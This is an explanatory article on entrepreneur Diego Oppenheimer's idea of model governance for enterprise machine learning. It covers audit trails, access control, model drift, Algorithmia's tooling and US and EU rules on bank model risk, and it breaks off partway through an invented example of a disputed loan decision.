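# Diego Oppenheimer on model governance, auditability and accountability in enterprise machine learning

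## Who is Diego Oppenheimer, and what does he mean by model governance?

Diego Oppenheimer is a software entrepreneur and investor who co-founded Algorithmia, a Seattle company that sold software for running machine learning models inside large organisations. A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a person write them. Banks use such models to score loan applications and stop fraudulent payments. From about 2018 Oppenheimer argued that a company running these models should control who can use them, know where each one came from and keep a record of what each one did.

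By 2021 he and Algorithmia were calling this "model governance", meaning how an organisation controls access to its models, applies policy to them and tracks what they do. The term is narrower than "AI governance", which usually also covers laws and public policy. Model governance in Oppenheimer's sense happens inside a company, and much of it is engineering.

### Career

Oppenheimer studied information systems and data analytics at Carnegie Mellon University. He then became a program manager at Microsoft, where he worked on the data products Excel, Power Pivot, SQL Server and Power BI. He held the job from 2008 to 2013, according to the venture firm NFX's investor profile. In Onalytica's *Interview with Diego Oppenheimer* (2021), he traced Algorithmia to that job, where he used predictive code from Microsoft's researchers and saw how hard it was to find models and use them.

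His co-founder, Kenny Daniel, had run into the same problem while studying for a PhD in AI. Researchers were building models, but "nobody was able to run them," Oppenheimer said in BigDATAwire's *Algorithmia Laser-Focused On ML Deployment and Management* (2019).

In MLOps Community's *Enterprise Security and Governance MLOps* (2021), Oppenheimer recalled that his teams at Microsoft could not ship any software without a threat model, a written analysis of how someone might attack it. He thought machine learning systems should have to meet the same requirement, though he expected nobody to enjoy the work.

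Oppenheimer and DataRobot, the Boston company that later bought Algorithmia, date Algorithmia's founding to 2014, while the Seattle news site GeekWire gives 2013. Algorithmia began as a marketplace where developers could find algorithms to add to their own applications, and later turned to helping companies deploy models themselves. That change probably shaped Oppenheimer's views considerably, because a large company that runs its own models on its own systems has to satisfy security staff, auditors and often a regulator.

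DataRobot (2021) announced the purchase on 27 July 2021. The price was not made public, according to TechTarget's *DataRobot acquires Algorithmia to further MLOps goal*. Oppenheimer stayed on as an executive vice president. On DataRobot's podcast, *More Intelligent Tomorrow*, he interviewed H.P. Bunaes of JPMorgan Chase, whom he introduced as an expert in governance and financial risk. He left in 2022. That October he became a partner and "CEO in residence" at Factory, a venture fund that invests in AI companies, according to The Org's *Diego Oppenheimer*. The undated NFX profile lists Factory as his current post.

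His role in Guardrails AI, which makes software checks for large language models, is less clear. His biography on the MLOps Community site describes him as a co-founder, and a second *Diego Oppenheimer* profile on The Org adds that he sits on the board. But when the legal AI company Harvey (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it was buying Guardrails AI, it named only Shreya Rajpal and Zayd Simjee as the co-founders who would join its staff. The announcement listed Factory among the investors but did not mention Oppenheimer. He seems to have helped start and fund the company without running it day to day.

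Most of the record of his views consists of interviews, company posts and press releases, and for most of the period he was selling a product that met the need he described. He was open about this. In the MLOps Community interview, which Algorithmia sponsored, a host asked how organisations balance data scientists' desire for freedom against security. Oppenheimer warned that his answer would be "super biased because we literally built a software platform for this". Later, discussing whether companies could automate security for machine learning, he again called himself "a little bit biased". His view that companies should buy a platform to manage models warrants more caution than his descriptions of how models behave.

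### What a deployed model is

A data scientist who trains a model usually ends up with a file of numbers and some code that applies them to new data. On its own, the model does nothing for the business. Deploying it means installing it where other programs can send it data and get answers back.

BigDATAwire described how this worked at Algorithmia in 2019. The data scientist submitted the finished model through Git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Algorithmia packed the model into a container, a bundle that also held the other software it needed, and ran it on the hardware the customer chose. The data scientist got back an API, in effect an address where the customer's other programs could send requests.

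A model is in production once live business depends on its answers. Oppenheimer sharply distinguished production from development, where people gather data, train models and try things out. A production system runs all the time and is part of how the organisation works, so it faces much closer scrutiny. He gave the example of banks that take down and rebuild all their systems every week to make sure every security patch is in place. He said a team may need two months to get its model ready, and then another six to automate that weekly rebuild without interrupting the service.

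All of that would apply to any important software. Oppenheimer distinguishes models from other software as "probabilistic code versus deterministic code". The terms are loose, since many deployed models always return the same answer for the same input, but that answer is an estimate. A payroll program that adds up hours correctly today will still do so next year, whereas a model is right only some of the time, and how often depends on how closely today's data resemble the data it learned from. As Oppenheimer told the MLOps Community, "the code doesn't change, but things change cause the data changed".

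Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on last year's card payments. The bank handles 10,000 payments a day, of which 50 are fraudulent. At first the model flags 100 payments a day and 40 of them are fraudulent, so it catches 80% of the fraud and 60% of its alerts are false. Over the following year, honest customers start to buy more from foreign websites, which the model learned to score as risky, and thieves switch to small purchases, which it learned to score as safe. Now it flags 200 payments a day and 20 of them are fraudulent, so it catches 40% of the fraud and 90% of its alerts are false.

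The bank's model has drifted, meaning its accuracy has declined as live data has come to differ from the data it was trained on. Nobody has changed the code and no error message has appeared, so a check on whether the software is running would miss the problem. The bank can measure the decline only by comparing the model's answers with what really happened, and it may not learn which payments were fraudulent until customers complain weeks later.

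Algorithmia's explainer, now available as DataRobot's *What is Model Governance?*, is slightly confusing on this point because it states that models "are programmed to continue learning as they run" and can pick up biases that way. Some models do keep training on live data, but many stay fixed until someone retrains them. The fraud model above goes wrong because it stayed the same while customers and thieves changed.

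Now suppose the bank retrains the model and replaces the old version. A customer then complains that the bank wrongly blocked a payment in March. To answer, the bank has to know which version was running in March and what data and code went into it. A deployed model's lineage is the record that links it to its data, code and earlier versions. The bank needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of calls, changes and approvals that someone else can check. The trail shows what the model received and returned that day and who had approved the version in use. The bank also needs access control, the rules on which people and programs may call, change or deploy a model, to be confident that nobody could have swapped the model without permission.

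MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the wider practice of deploying, running and updating models reliably. In GitHub's *How MLOps can drive governance for machine learning* (2021), Oppenheimer defined it as "the discipline of delivering machine learning models through repeatable and efficient workflows". Repeatability connects MLOps to governance because an automated process can record the source of every model version as it runs, while the lineage of a version installed by hand depends on someone remembering to record it.

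### From deployment to governance, 2018 to 2021

Before Oppenheimer turned to governance, he spoke about how to get models into use at all, at a data conference in New York in September 2018. Oppenheimer (2018) wrote in *Deploying machine learning models in the enterprise* that most corporate spending on data science was ending up in PowerPoint slides or perhaps a dashboard. He blamed a mismatch between models and the systems companies already had. Models needed short bursts of heavy computing, often on different hardware, and the people who built them often used different programming languages from the rest of the company and had little experience of writing production code. He said that handing models to an ordinary operations team was "like showing up to Seaworld with a giraffe" and assuming the staff could care for it because they already look after large mammals.

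The abstract for that talk lists eight topics, the last of which is "Maintaining auditability." It does not use the word "governance," but two of the other topics, standard versioning and analytics on how and where models are being used, later fell under Algorithmia's definition of governance.

The term "governance" first appears in 2019, as a minor theme. O'Reilly's *Diego Oppenheimer* (2019), the speaker page for a New York conference that April, describes his talk on the tools a business needs to automate deployment. It lists "maintain governance" as one of four aims, alongside improving model performance, lowering computing costs and leaving data scientists free to do data science. BigDATAwire's article from the same month does not mention governance, and in it he was still talking about the "last mile" between a finished model and a working one. In September he spoke about how machine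 learning changes the way companies build and maintain software. O'Reilly's *Diego Oppenheimer* (2019) shows that the organisers filed this talk under "Model Development, Governance, Operations", though its short description mentions infrastructure, operations, staffing and training.

On 3 March 2021, Algorithmia (2021) launched new reporting tools and presented governance as the main reason to buy them, citing its own survey of businesses. In an interview GitHub published eight days later, Oppenheimer described automated deployment as a component of governance, whereas two years earlier governance had been one of the aims of automated deployment. In April he told Onalytica that he was "most focused on DevOps, governance and security", DevOps being the practice of having the same teams build and run software.

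Oppenheimer connected the two subjects in July 2021, when he told the MLOps Community that putting an API in front of a model is easier than getting the model through an organisation's security and governance requirements, which might take six months in a bank. He was still trying to explain why models fail to reach production, but he had changed his mind about the main cause, or at least about which cause to stress. He may have learned this from customers in banking and insurance, but Algorithmia was also selling governance by then, and the public record does not separate the two influences. A few abstracts and interviews are thin evidence for how someone's thinking developed, and abstracts are partly advertisements.

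### The 2021 definition

TechBeacon's 2021 article *Why you should prioritize governance of ML and AI* gives the fullest account of what model governance covers. It defines governance as the overall process for how an organisation "controls access, implements policy, and tracks activity for ML models". The article has no byline, and its author writes as "we" on behalf of Algorithmia. Oppenheimer, Algorithmia's chief executive, is the likely author because he has a TechBeacon contributor page, but that page does not connect him to this article. Algorithmia's explainer gives the same definition almost word for word, adding only that an organisation should also track the models' results. The definition is best treated as the company's wording, which Oppenheimer supported.

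Controlling access comes first, which for the fraud model means that the bank's payment system may send it transactions and only a few people may replace it. Ordinary software needs such limits too, but Oppenheimer gave an extra reason for models. Someone who can send a model enough inputs and study the answers may be able to work out how it decides, and then get around it. He thought this was "pretty hard" to do, and much less of a worry for a model that only a company's own machines can reach than for one that anyone on the internet can query.

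Implementing policy means turning an organisation's rules into steps that a model has to go through. Oppenheimer told GitHub that some organisations require several approvals for each deployment and allow deployment only through an automated process. The rules need not come from a regulator. Algorithmia insisted that governance was "about far more" than legal compliance, and wanted companies to apply their existing IT policies to their models.

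This makes the second part very broad. Oppenheimer counted cost control as governance, and of the five "reporting and governance capabilities" that Algorithmia launched in March 2021, three dealt with costs, billing or usage charges. Those would be useful to a finance department, but they have little to do with whether a model's decisions are sound.

The last part, tracking activity, deals most directly with drift. Algorithmia wanted companies to document and version their models and record their inputs and outputs, so that staff could act quickly when results started to shift. At the bank, someone watching the daily count of alerts would see it climb from 100 to 200 and could investigate before the complaints came in. Another benefit, according to the explainer, is that a company with proper records can still tell who owns a model after its author has left.

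The definition mostly concerns models that are already running. Banks had an older practice, model risk management, which means validating, monitoring and documenting models to limit the losses their errors cause. Algorithmia complained that most organisations put this work mainly into testing models and inspecting paperwork before deployment. Focusing on what happens afterwards is a sensible response to drift, but the definition offers less guidance on whether a company should use a model for a given purpose in the first place. Algorithmia promises in its explainer that auditing a credit-scoring model in production will "make sure no biases are involved", but records of inputs and outputs only provide evidence for that check. Someone at the bank still has to decide what counts as unfair treatment of a loan applicant, and the definition does not specify who.

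## Why did he say companies need governance, and what did he expect of regulation?

Oppenheimer's main argument for governance was that a company has to balance several risks, and he warned against too much control as well as too little. He made this argument in July 2021, when an MLOps Community host asked what stood in the way of "bulletproof" machine learning systems. He replied that no software is bulletproof, but that a company can decide which risks to take.

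### The three risks

He described operational risk as the risk that something goes wrong and the company loses a lot of money, and brand risk as the risk that something goes wrong and the company looks very bad. His example of brand risk was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut off after people got it to make racist remarks. A company can lower both risks by tightening its controls. But if it tightens them until a model takes 24 months to reach production, it faces strategic risk, which is what it loses by not using the model. He pictured a pendulum with strategic risk on one side and operational and brand risk on the other.

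Oppenheimer credited nobody for the pendulum idea in 2021. In DataRobot's *You Can't Be in Business and Not Take Risks* (2022), he credited it to his guest, the banker H.P. Bunaes, calling it one of his "favorite HP teachings". Bunaes pointed out more bluntly that a bank can minimise its risk by shutting its doors.

Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the bank's drifted fraud model catches 20 fraudulent payments a day instead of 40. If each missed payment costs $200, every day without a retrained model costs the bank $4,000, and a 90-day review costs $360,000. If the new model has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so the review isn't worth the delay even if it would catch every fault. A week of automated tests costs $28,000 in delay and is worth running if it catches half of all faults, because that saves $50,000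 on average. But if the fault would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million, far more than the cost of the 90-day review.

The right amount of control therefore depends on the model. Bunaes wanted the low-risk uses, roughly 80% of the total, to "fly through" while the bank slowed down the rest. He thought a bank that designs its controls for its riskiest model will be unable to make progress. He also recalled a data scientist who needed to refresh a model every week but had to wait three weeks for approval of each change. People in that position start building things on their own, outside the controls.

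Oppenheimer had reasoned similarly in 2021. He advised engineers to start from what the business uses the model for, ask what would happen if it were wrong, and work back to how it could go wrong. He struggled to see much harm in someone manipulating Spotify's recommendations, beyond an obscure artist collecting undeserved royalties. He would not tell every company to worry about security from its first day, but he wanted each to make that choice consciously. Algorithmia's TechBeacon article is stricter. It states that "An ML initiative of any size requires governance" and that a company that neglects it could endanger the whole business. The two positions are compatible if governance for a small project can be very light, but the article does not say so.

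A weakness of the argument is that all three risks are to the company. If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant bears most of the loss. The bank counts that loss only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit, bad press or lost business.

By 2022 Oppenheimer was calling good governance a competitive advantage. He told Bunaes that in the previous six months, for the first time in his career, he had heard heads of financial institutions describe it that way, "potentially behind closed doors". He compared deploying models without proper infrastructure to driving on a dirt road, where even the best car will skid if it goes too fast. People drive faster on a highway, he said, even though it has police and toll booths. Bunaes agreed and expected banks with efficient controls to keep better data scientists and get models into use sooner and at lower cost.

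This is plausible, and it follows from the pendulum argument. If a company can make its checks faster without making them weaker, it lowers strategic risk without raising the other two. But the only evidence offered is private remarks by unnamed executives and the agreement of a sympathetic guest. Neither man compared how quickly well-governed and badly governed banks deploy models, or how much they lose when models fail.

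### The survey behind "the top challenge"

In December 2020, Algorithmia also announced the results of a survey of 403 business leaders involved in machine learning at companies with at least $100 million in revenue (Algorithmia, 2020). It called the study blind, which seems to mean that respondents did not know who had commissioned it. According to *Algorithmia 2021 Enterprise Trends in Machine Learning*, a bilingual copy of the survey report on Alibaba Cloud's developer site, an independent third party was involved and the sample was random.

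In the survey, 56% of respondents reported trouble with governance, security and auditability, which Algorithmia called the top challenge "by far". Sixty-seven percent said they had to comply with several sets of regulations, and only 8% said they had none.

Algorithmia was careless with the first figure. The TechBeacon article gives it as 58%, which may just be a slip. Algorithmia attributed the 56% to "all organizations" in the December announcement but to "IT leaders" in its product launch the following March. The finding also changed. Respondents ranked these issues as "a concern" in December and "a major concern" in March, while in Oppenheimer's interview with GitHub they "struggle" with them. If the 56% refers only to IT leaders, it is a share of a smaller group whose size Algorithmia did not state.

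"By far" is also an exaggeration. The next most common problem, getting machine learning to work with a company's other technology, was reported by 49%. In a random sample of 403 people, each of those percentages has a margin of error of about five points, so governance probably did come first, but not by much. It also had an advantage because the survey combined governance, security and auditability in a single item, which a manager worried only about hackers would presumably have chosen.

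Oppenheimer did not mention governance in his quotation for the December announcement. He said that before the pandemic companies had worried most about a shortage of skilled staff, and that they now worried more about getting models into production faster and making sure they kept performing. That comparison is weak because a change between the two years could come from a change in who answered the survey. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Algorithmia 2020 State of Enterprise Machine Learning*, the previous year's survey combined 303 people who did not know that Algorithmia was asking with 442 who did.

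The same survey's results also favoured products like Algorithmia's. Companies that bought software for managing their models reportedly spent 19–21% less on infrastructure than those that built their own, and took 31% less time to deploy a model. Respondents chose their annual infrastructure cost from ranges such as $51,000–$100,000. Algorithmia calculated one percentage from the bottom of each range and the other from the top, so "19–21%" is not a margin of error. For the highest range, "more than $10M", it used $10 million both times, which hides any differences among the biggest spenders. Infrastructure costs may not include the vendor's fee or the salaries of the people running the system. Companies with unusual or demanding models may also be more likely to build their own systems, and they would spend more even if they bought one.

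The survey is reasonable evidence that many managers at large companies were thinking about governance, security or audits in late 2020. It cannot show whether weak governance had harmed those companies or whether any particular controls would have helped. That would require tracking what happened to their models.

### Four obstacles

Why would so many companies find governance hard? The TechBeacon article gives four reasons:

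- Companies are unclear on good practice because the field is young.
- The rules are still changing and are hard to turn into concrete steps.
- Existing tools are manual and incomplete, often because each team has put together its own.
- Machine learning does not fit easily into a company's existing IT policies, especially when the company treats it as a one-off project.

Oppenheimer made the first three points under his own name in the March 2021 launch announcement, where he complained of "a patchwork of disparate tools and manual processes". The remedies in the article include outside expertise and a "complete solution" for running models, which is roughly what Algorithmia sold. But the article also attributes the problems to competing priorities, which software cannot fix. Data scientists want their models in use quickly, operations staff want nothing to break, risk managers want controls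 and business teams want revenue. Unless someone gets them to agree, each group handles only its own concern, leaving gaps between them.

Bunaes's comments suggest that the fourth reason, the poor fit with IT policy, may partly reflect a problem with the policy. Oppenheimer had spoken approvingly of companies starting to manage AI "the same way we manage software", and when he asked what mistakes they were making, Bunaes answered that one was treating AI like any other software. Procedures written for ordinary software don't allow for drift, and their approvals are too slow for a model that may need retraining every week. Oppenheimer then took the narrower position that companies can borrow a lot from software practice but should look for the places where it doesn't work for AI.

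### Compliance and responsible AI

Oppenheimer told Bunaes that companies had wrongly seen their compliance and model risk staff as an "impediment to the business", and that these staff were becoming partners in moving faster.

"Responsible AI" usually means something wider, including whether a system treats people fairly and whether anyone can explain its decisions. Oppenheimer said early in the 2022 conversation that he and Bunaes would get to the subject, but Bunaes raised its substance. Bunaes expected regulators to pay more attention to fairness towards individuals, because models learn from what may be decades of biased decisions. A bank that turns someone down for a mortgage also has to explain why to the borrower and its regulators. It needs to explain both the individual decision and how the model works overall.

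Oppenheimer responded to the part of that answer about monitoring models after deployment. He said a company should be able to say at all times "who called, what, when, with what data, and why". He did not take up fairness or refusals of credit. In closing, he returned to competitive advantage and the "existential risk" for organisations that miss out on AI. Hosting the interview does not make the points about fairness and credit refusals his, although a single interview does not prove that he was indifferent to them.

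Records of access and changes cannot by themselves explain a model's decisions or establish that they are fair. Suppose a lender's log shows that on 3 May version 12 of its model received an application listing an income of $30,000 and returned a score of 0.42, which led to a refusal. The lender can prove which model made the decision and that nobody had tampered with it. It cannot tell the applicant what counted against them without a separate analysis of how different inputs would have changed the score. It also cannot tell whether applicants from one ethnic group are refused more often than others with similar finances, unless it can link the log to information about ethnicity, which it may not hold.

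Access control can protect an unfair model by preventing anyone without permission from changing it. Records make unfairness easier to find and correct, because an investigator can use the stored inputs, versions and outcomes to rerun old decisions and identify the people the model harmed. But someone has to investigate and have the authority to withdraw the model.

### The rules banks already had

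Oppenheimer said in March 2021 that "regulations are undefined" and that companies had to "invest significant resources" to keep up with them. This fairly described the law on AI in general. The same month, five US financial regulators asked the public how financial firms use and govern AI and whether any rules needed clarifying, according to the CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views*.

It was less true of banks, the customers he talked about most. For ten years they had had detailed guidance on models, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve letter number. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, which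 covers a machine learning model that scores loans. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused" model outputs, so a sound model used for the wrong purpose is also a risk.

The 2011 guidance already contained much of what Algorithmia later recommended. Regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, listing each one's purpose, inputs, restrictions and responsible staff. Banks also had to document models well enough for someone unfamiliar with them to understand, compare predictions with real outcomes, and be stricter where a failure would do more damage. Algorithmia complained in 2021 that companies concentrated on checks before deployment, although regulators had already asked banks to check models afterwards too.

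SR 11-7's guiding principle is "effective challenge", which Algorithmia's definition leaves out. It means critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. They need technical skill, enough standing for others to act on their findings, and an incentive to find fault, which is stronger if they did not build the model. A platform can supply these people with evidence, but the bank has to appoint them and back them when they object.

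In June 2022 Oppenheimer told Bunaes that he had not seen "a ton of new stuff" for banks since SR 11-7, and that he had seen more collaboration between regulators and banks over compliance. He was about right, because SR 11-7, the 2011 framework, was still in place, though regulators had added an OCC handbook and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

### What changed in 2026

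On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, supersedes both SR 11-7 and the money-laundering statement. Most of the old structure survives, including effective challenge and monitoring after deployment, but the new version asks less of banks:

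| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All banks, with simpler practices for smaller ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Model inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Documentation | Model risk management is ineffective without it | It "helps to support" model risk management |
| Harm from models | Includes damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |

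The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. For a model that a bank judges immaterial, it may be enough to identify the model and monitor its performance.

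The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 was meant to fight the risk of using bad models, whereas SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models, which is Oppenheimer's strategic risk. There is some support for this reading in the new text, as regulators call continued use of models "essential" to banks' competitiveness. Brand risk now gets less recognition, since the guidance no longer lists reputation among the harms. The guidance does not discuss fairness either, so Bunaes's forecast of closer attention to it did not come true here, though US laws against lending discrimination are separate from this guidance.

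SR 26-2 covers AI models other than generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. It therefore applies to a bank's machine learning model for credit scoring but not to its chatbot. The regulators said they left these systems out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that banks should rely on their general risk management for them. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change.

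Despite the exclusion, regulators were asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In the autumn the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a presidential order. One of the framework's sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". The framework suggests that controls could grow stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can initiate payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is close to what Oppenheimer and Bunaes had recommended, although most of the framework lists things that examiners "may" consider.

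### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and made record-keeping a legal duty. Under Article 12 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a "high-risk" AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Models that score people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but models that detect financial fraud do not. Suppliers must also examine their training data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it.

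This is the closest legal equivalent to the audit trail Oppenheimer wanted, but companies do not have to comply yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law postponing them took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that decide access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU law already regulates.

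## Which controls did he propose, and how do they work?

Oppenheimer said on the DataRobot podcast that a company should always be able to say "who called, what, when, with what data, and why". This also works as a test of whether the company controls its models. Most of the controls he proposed either help a company answer those questions or make its models harder to tamper with.

### The five-part question

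A company can answer most of the question by saving a log entry every time a program calls a model. For a bank's loan model, an entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part of the question | Field in the log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who called? | The account that sent the request | Branch loan system |
| What? | The model and its exact version | Loan model, version 40 |
| When? | Date and time | 10 March, 14:05 |
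| With what data? | The input, or a link to a stored copy | Income $42,000, debts $18,000, three years in current job |
| Why? | The purpose of the call | Decide loan application 7316 |

The five parts do not explicitly include the model's answer, which the bank would also have to save to check the decision later.

Oppenheimer did not explain whether "why" meant the purpose of the call or the reason the model gave a particular score. The program that makes the call can supply the purpose, though the entry is only as reliable as that program. Recording the purpose is useful because it would reveal that the marketing department had started using the loan model to choose whom to send offers to. The log cannot supply the reason for a score.

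Neither Oppenheimer's question nor the term "model governance" was new. In 2018, Sridhar, Subramanian and colleagues had already proposed a way to track the "who, where, what, when, and how" of a prediction in *Model Governance*. Their "how" refers to the way a prediction came about, so it overlaps with lineage, which Oppenheimer's question does not mention separately.

### From development to production

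Oppenheimer described his controls piecemeal, mostly in his July 2021 interview with the MLOps Community. Algorithmia's documentation gives details of how some of them worked. Suppose a bank applied them to a new loan model.

The data scientists would begin by talking to the bank's security team. Oppenheimer wanted this to be about the second conversation anyone had when planning a live system. He thought it unfair to expect a machine learning engineer to know every software process in a large company. He expected security staff to learn that a model can go wrong while its code stays the same, and data scientists to learn about requirements such as the weekly rebuild before designing a system that could not survive it. O'Reilly's *Delivering Business Value Through ML Governance* gives a first-hand account of projects losing months "more than once" because nobody had considered governance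 and security at the start. That supports his advice, although the chapter relies on Algorithmia's survey for some of its other evidence.

The two teams would then write a threat model, as Oppenheimer had done with security staff at Microsoft. He thought machine learning needed its own kind because a security team could protect the network, the containers and the logins and still miss an attack on the model itself. For the loan model, the teams would ask whether it could leak applicants' personal data, whether someone could corrupt the data it learns from, and whether a dishonest broker could submit hundreds of trial applications to discover what gets approved.

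While building the model, the data scientists would install software packages only from a source the bank controls. Oppenheimer used to joke about companies that locked everything down but let their data scientists install any package from a public library, where an attacker could plant malicious code. The usual remedy is a private mirror, an internal copy of the library in which the company decides which packages are available. Algorithmia's software supported private mirrors from the second quarter of 2020, according to the company's *Release Notes* (2021).

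When the model was ready, a data scientist would submit it and an automated process would scan it for security flaws, package it and install it. The bank could also require people to approve each deployment, as Oppenheimer had told GitHub some organisations did. Algorithmia's tools could run tests at this point and publish a new version only if it passed. One example in Algorithmia's *Deploy Models via CI/CD* requires an image classifier to return an accuracy figure of at least 0.7. But tests were optional, and in the setup for GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, the process skipped testing if the team had supplied no test cases. An automated deployment therefore shows that a model went through the process, but someone still has to check what the process included.

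The same process would link the deployed model to its source. Algorithmia's *Github Action for Continuous Deployment from an ML Repo at Github* (2020) describes a tool that saved a small file, called a manifest, alongside each model. The manifest recorded the model's code repository, the saved code change that triggered the upload, the time of the upload and a hash of the model file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. Before using the model, the bank's program could recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the manifest. This would expose a swapped file, unless whoever swapped it could also edit the manifest.

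Once the model was live, every program that called it would have to identify itself. Algorithmia used API keys for this, which are secret strings that belong to an account, as its *API Keys* explains. A key doesn't necessarily identify a person. If every branch used the same key, it would identify the same caller for every loan application in the country. The calling program would also have to specify a version of the model. Algorithmia's *Algorithm versioning scheme* recommends that live services request an exact version, because a program that requests the "latest" one can start getting different answers as soon as someone publishes an update.

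Oppenheimer said in 2021 that Algorithmia had already set up the record of who called each model, when and with what data. The company's documentation suggests that this was only partly automatic. Its monitoring tool, Algorithmia Insights, recorded the time, the model's version, how long the call took and a request ID, a unique label for that call. To record the model's inputs and answers, developers had to write code for each value they wanted to report, up to 25 numbers per call. Someone also had to switch the tool on for every new version of a model. To find the account behind a call, an administrator could search Algorithmia's system logs by request ID. This information was therefore spread over several records, and a customer had to make sure that all of them existed and that it could connect them.

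Monitoring uses these records to look for problems. SiliconANGLE's *Algorithmia debuts a monitoring tool to prevent drift in machine learning models* (2020) reported that Insights combined technical measurements such as running time with measures of the model's confidence and accuracy, and that customers could send both to Datadog, a separate monitoring service. Monitoring can also catch faults in the incoming data. Bunaes had seen a model stop working because "some key piece of data disappeared from the data stream" and nobody knew.

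If the share of refused loans doubled on the morning after an update, the bank could roll back to the previous version of the model while staff investigated. Algorithmia made this easier by guaranteeing that the code of a published version would never change. The guarantee did not cover data that the code reads from elsewhere, so an old version could still behave differently from before. Rollback also does little against drift, since the previous version is older and has probably drifted further.

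Large companies employ site reliability engineers, who keep live systems running and respond to alarms at any hour. Oppenheimer described how one of them might get up, rule out a network fault, decide the model was at fault and then have to wake a data scientist. When he asked one of his hosts, a machine learning engineer, whether he carried a pager for his models, the host said no. Oppenheimer expected companies to train some reliability engineers in machine learning so that they could diagnose a model, or at least roll it back, without waiting for a data scientist. He thought this more likely than data scientists becoming reliability engineers.

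### Building the controls once

Oppenheimer wanted the IT department to provide all this as a service, so that a data scientist could submit a model and find the scans, logins and logs already in place. He compared it to bowling with the guard rails up, where players can throw as hard as they like without the ball going in the gutter.

His reason was partly historical. Before machine learning spread, financial analysts wrote a statistical model and gave it to a software engineer, who added security while rewriting it for live use. Rewriting was slow, but that mattered less when models seldom changed. A company that keeps retraining its models cannot rewrite each one, so it has to secure the environment in which they all run. He also thought that engineers should not have to learn "how to do this every single time there's a new use case". One of Algorithmia's templates applies this idea on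 a small scale. IT staff fill in the deployment settings and hand the template to the data scientists, who can then deploy new versions without repeating the setup.

This was also an argument for buying Algorithmia's product, but it is a good one for a company with many models. If 50 teams each design their own log, an auditor has to learn 50 formats and will probably find that some teams forgot to record the version. The drawback is that a mistake in a shared platform, such as giving the wrong people permission to replace models, affects all 50 teams at once. For a company with one low-risk model, a platform may also cost more than it saves.

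### The March 2021 release

Algorithmia announced on 3 March 2021 that examiners and auditors would be able to review a model's results, the history of changes to it, and a record of data errors, past failures and what staff had done about them. This part of the launch came closest to Oppenheimer's later test. The rest was cost and usage reports and a panel where administrators could view and export the figures.

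Algorithmia's governance reports mostly measured usage. *Advanced Governance Reporting* lists storage, memory, processor time, estimated cost, and the number of calls and errors, all totalled by day. Those totals could show that the loan model ran 3,000 times on 10 March and failed 12 times, but not what it decided about application 7316. A separate error log, introduced in the second quarter of 2021, recorded the time, the type of error and part of the input for failed calls. It was off by default, and ordinary users could see only the last seven days. A bad loan decision would not normally appear in the log, because the software would have run without an error.

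In the same announcement, Algorithmia claimed that business and IT leaders had realised that what happens after deployment is "even more important" than testing and validation beforehand, but it gave no evidence for that ranking. In 2022, Bunaes similarly reported that chief model risk officers had told him their focus was moving to deployed models. He gave a good reason for the change: a bank with thousands of live models can easily lose track of what data each one uses and who relies on its results.

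Both men were right that testing a model before deployment cannot detect later changes. But whether monitoring matters more than testing should depend on how quickly a company finds out that its model was wrong. A shop can see within hours that customers are ignoring its recommendations, but a bank may wait a year to see whether borrowers repay, and by then it will have made a year of bad loans if its model is faulty. Algorithmia acknowledged in its announcement that the effects of a failure "may not be known for some time", which is a reason to test more carefully before deployment as well as to monitor afterwards.

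### A disputed loan

The controls should handle cases like this invented one. The bank refuses application 7316 on Wednesday 10 March, and the applicant complains 12 weeks later, on 2 June. The bank retrains its loan model every Monday, so it used version 40 to make the decision, but version 52 is now live.

Staff first need to find the original call, because putting the application through the live model would test the wrong version. The call is easy to find if the loan system saved the request ID with the application. If it did not, staff have to search by time, and several branches may have sent applications in the same minute. The call record shows that version 40 received the request at 14:05, and the system logs show that the request came from the branch loan system's account. To learn which employee entered the application, the bank has to look in the loan system itself.

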